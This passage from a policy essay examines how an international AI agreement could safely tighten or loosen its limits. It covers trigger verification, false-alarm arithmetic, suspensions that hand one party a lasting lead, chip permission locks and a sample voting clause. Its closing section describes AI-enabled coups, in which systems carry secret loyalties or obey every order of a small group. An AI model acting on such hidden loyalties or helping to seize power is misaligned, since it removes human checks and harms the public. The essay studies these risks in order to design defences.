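Anthropic changed the underlying promise instead. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors were moving ahead, according to Semafor. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version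 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The argument about pausing alone is strong, but both companies can rewrite their policies without anyone else's consent. Vermeule found the same weakness in Ackerman's statute. A binding agreement could solve that problem if each party could see that the others were complying. Scientific American reported that Anthropic, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, also wanted a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed down.

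In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators could also tell the other parties whether a rival had loosened its safeguards, so that nobody had to rely on rumours.

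### What could trigger a clause

The table compares four possible triggers. Finke warns that someone could stage incidents, and Scher and colleagues describe the ways to check computing power. The other assessments are inferences.

| Trigger | How others can check it | How a party could stage or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute readings | Satellite images, power use, chip records and inspections | Hard to fake on a large scale, easier to hide at many small sites |
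| Incident reports | The damage may be visible, but its cause is often disputed | Cause an incident, or conceal one |
| Expert findings | Other experts can repeat the tests if they have access to the model | Choose the experts or the tests |
| A party's own declaration | Hardly at all | Make a false statement |

Compute readings are the hardest to stage. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but they expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The readings measure how much computing a party has done, not how dangerous the result is. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year, so after two years a developer might need only a ninth as much. A fixed limit would therefore protect less each year.

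A measure of capability could solve this, but companies would need to agree on one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a limit than they are.

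Incidents are easier to notice but much easier to stage. Finke worries that people who want to keep the limits will cause incidents to prevent their relaxation. A government that wanted to suspend its limits could equally stage an attack, as Marcos probably did in 1972, and claim that it needed better models for defence. A trigger should also not depend on the number of incidents, since a rise could reflect more crime or better reporting. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents for 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors.

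A party's own declaration is useful as a warning. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced while hosting a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Scher and colleagues had recommended hotlines between the two governments as an early measure. A quick call could help one side recognise that an apparent attack was an accident. But either side could make a false report as easily as a true one, so a call should lead to an investigation rather than a suspension.

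### How often an alarm is right

Even an honest alarm will often be wrong if crises are rare. Suppose that a true crisis occurs in 2% of quarters. A detector fires in 95% of the quarters with a crisis and in 5% of those without one. The chance that an alarm is right is then:

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%

The table shows the average results over 10,000 quarters, 200 of which contain a crisis, if the parties use a second detector that is equally good and makes its errors independently.

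| Rule for acting | Crises caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Both detectors fire | 180.5 | 24.5 | 88% |
| Either detector fires | 199.5 | 955.5 | 17% |

Requiring both detectors to trigger cuts false alarms from about one every five years to one a century, but misses nearly 10% of crises. That seems a sensible trade-off for a loosening clause, where a false alarm can start a race. For a brief pause, acting on either detector may be better, because it misses only one crisis in 400. It would also cause a needless pause about every two and a half years, which would be too often if pauses were long or expensive.

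The improvement depends on the detectors being independent. If a common fault set off both in 1% of quiet quarters, while each kept its overall false alarm rate of 5%, the share of correct alarms would fall from 88% to about 61%. If one party could trigger the first detector at will, only the second would offer any protection, and the share would return to 28%.

Two warnings coincided in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI was right to take them seriously, and it needed no outside proof to tighten its own safeguards. But both warnings concerned its own models, and it assessed Astra itself. A government that wants to suspend an international limit should need evidence from sources that no single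 company or government controls.

### What an expiry date cannot undo

A suspension of AI limits can change the parties' positions even if it ends on time, because the models trained during it remain, along with what the developers learned from building them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and most of the tasks are in software. At that rate of doubling, a 90-day suspension would multiply the length by 2^(90/110), or about 1.8. If a model could manage a 27-hour task at the start, its successor could manage a task of about 48 hours by the end. Four such suspensions, even years apart, would multiply the length almost tenfold.

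This is only a rough guide, because the trend describes the whole industry and one party might move faster or slower. But it shows why an expiry date alone gives weak protection. If one party suspends its limits for 90 days and the others do not, the limits preserve its advantage when they return, because the others can no longer legally catch up. This gives each party a reason to suspend first.

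A loosening clause therefore needs rules for the models made under it. The parties could delete the models, but a secret copy would be hard to find. Sharing the models would remove the advantage but spread the danger. The parties could also keep them in monitored facilities, allow only the use that justified the suspension, and forbid developers to train successors with them. This third option seems best, although it relies on inspectors and cannot erase what engineers have learned.

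Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, developers could keep using models that existed when it began but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A similar cap on models trained during a suspension would limit later improvements but would not make an already dangerous model safe.

### Permissions built into chips

If a party ignored the end of a suspension, chips that stop working without regular permission could give the other parties some leverage. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that would let a chip keep running only if several parties approved. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. Their draft does not depend on these devices, and Finke assumes they will not be available.

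The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that chip controls strong enough for governments to trust would take two to five years to develop. Replacing existing chips might take another four years, though they think engineers could retrofit them in one or two if the parties already knew where the chips were. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner bypass a lock, and an owner could refuse a software update that added the lock. Locking known chips also wouldn't stop someone from running a copied model on hidden ones.

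The locks would create a tightening power too. If every chip needed frequent approval, a few governments could withhold it and shut down another country's hospitals and businesses along with its research. Using two permissions could reduce this danger, though neither draft proposes it. A long-term permission would cover ordinary work within the limits, and a short-term one would allow larger training runs during a suspension. If the parties failed to renew the short-term permission, the chips would return to ordinary work instead of switching off.

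### A worked clause

The clause below combines these elements for an imaginary council of nine parties. The last column shows which parts existing proposals suggest and which are only inferred from the earlier cases. The exact vote counts are illustrative.

| | To tighten limits | To loosen limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying the facts | The Director-General gives written reasons, and an independent panel reviews them within 14 days | The panel must confirm two kinds of evidence from separate sources | Director-General's power from Scher and colleagues, panel inferred from South Korea and the Philippines |
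| First vote | After 30 days, five of nine | Before the suspension begins, seven of nine | 30 days from Scher and colleagues, prior vote inferred from Weimar |
| Renewal | 60 days each time, with six votes and then seven | 30 days each time, with new evidence and seven votes | Rising majorities from Ackerman, new evidence inferred from Hungary |
| Early end | Five members, or the panel if the facts no longer hold | Any three members | Inferred from Weimar and the United States |
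| Equal treatment | The same limit for every party | Named training runs for a stated purpose, with the models kept under seal | Inferred from the Fable 5 order and the problem of lasting gains |
| Beyond reach | Votes, membership, inspections and amendments | The same | Inferred from India and Poland |

Suppose one party reports a secret training project in a state outside the agreement. The panel would look for signs of large-scale computing and for separate evidence of the project's purpose, such as testimony from a whistleblower. If it found both, and seven members agreed, the parties could start the training runs they had named. Three weeks later, a member that had voted yes might conclude the project was harmless. That member and the two that had voted no could then end the suspension the same day.

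The party that raised the alarm would neither certify it nor control the vote. A majority could not prolong the suspension once support for it fell below the level needed to start it. Nobody could suspend inspections, so the parties would still see what the others were doing.

The United States and China might refuse to join a council that could outvote them. The agreement could require both to be among the seven and let either of them end a suspension alone. Scher and colleagues already let each country stop an emergency change from lasting more than thirty days. These terms would make the clause more acceptable to the great powers, but they would also let either one block a justified suspension.

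A stubborn minority could do the same, and the two-evidence rule would miss some real crises. Parties that felt trapped might leave or cheat. An agreement can reduce that pressure by providing for foreseeable needs without invoking emergency powers. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and safety testing, subject to a veto. The body could treat defensive cybersecurity tools the same way.

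War is the hardest case, because the parties most likely to want a suspension would also have the least reason to trust one another. Most security exceptions give states at war more freedom, but under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as Finke notes, a state that is fighting when its withdrawal would take effect stays bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could copy this rule. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which suggests that the leading AI powers would be hard to persuade.

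### When machines carry out the orders

Preventing the abuse of emergency clauses has often depended on people refusing to take part, like the South Korean officers who disobeyed Yoon. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A leader who seizes power has always needed many others to fight, administer and keep secrets. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed every order, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

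They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy systems loyal to them, an insider could give a system a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. Their proposals include building systems that refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several institutions.

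The first answer raises the question of who decides what counts as a coup. A system that made its own broad judgements about legality might obstruct a lawful government, and whoever trained it could slant those judgements. A narrower rule would be easier to test. A system enforcing an AI agreement could refuse any order unless it had a valid certificate, the required number of signed votes and an expiry date that had not passed. The system would not have to decide whether the crisis was real. This rule is an inference from the South Korean vote, and it would fail if one party could forge the votes or secretly retrain the system.

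The same concern applies to chip controls. Scher and colleagues list remote shutdown as a possible verification tool, and it would let the Council disable a data centre without the help of anyone who worked there. The speed of remote shutdown may justify using it for a short pause. For irreversible actions, such as destroying chips or attacking a data centre, the agreement could require people from several countries to approve and carry out each step, so that some of them could still refuse.
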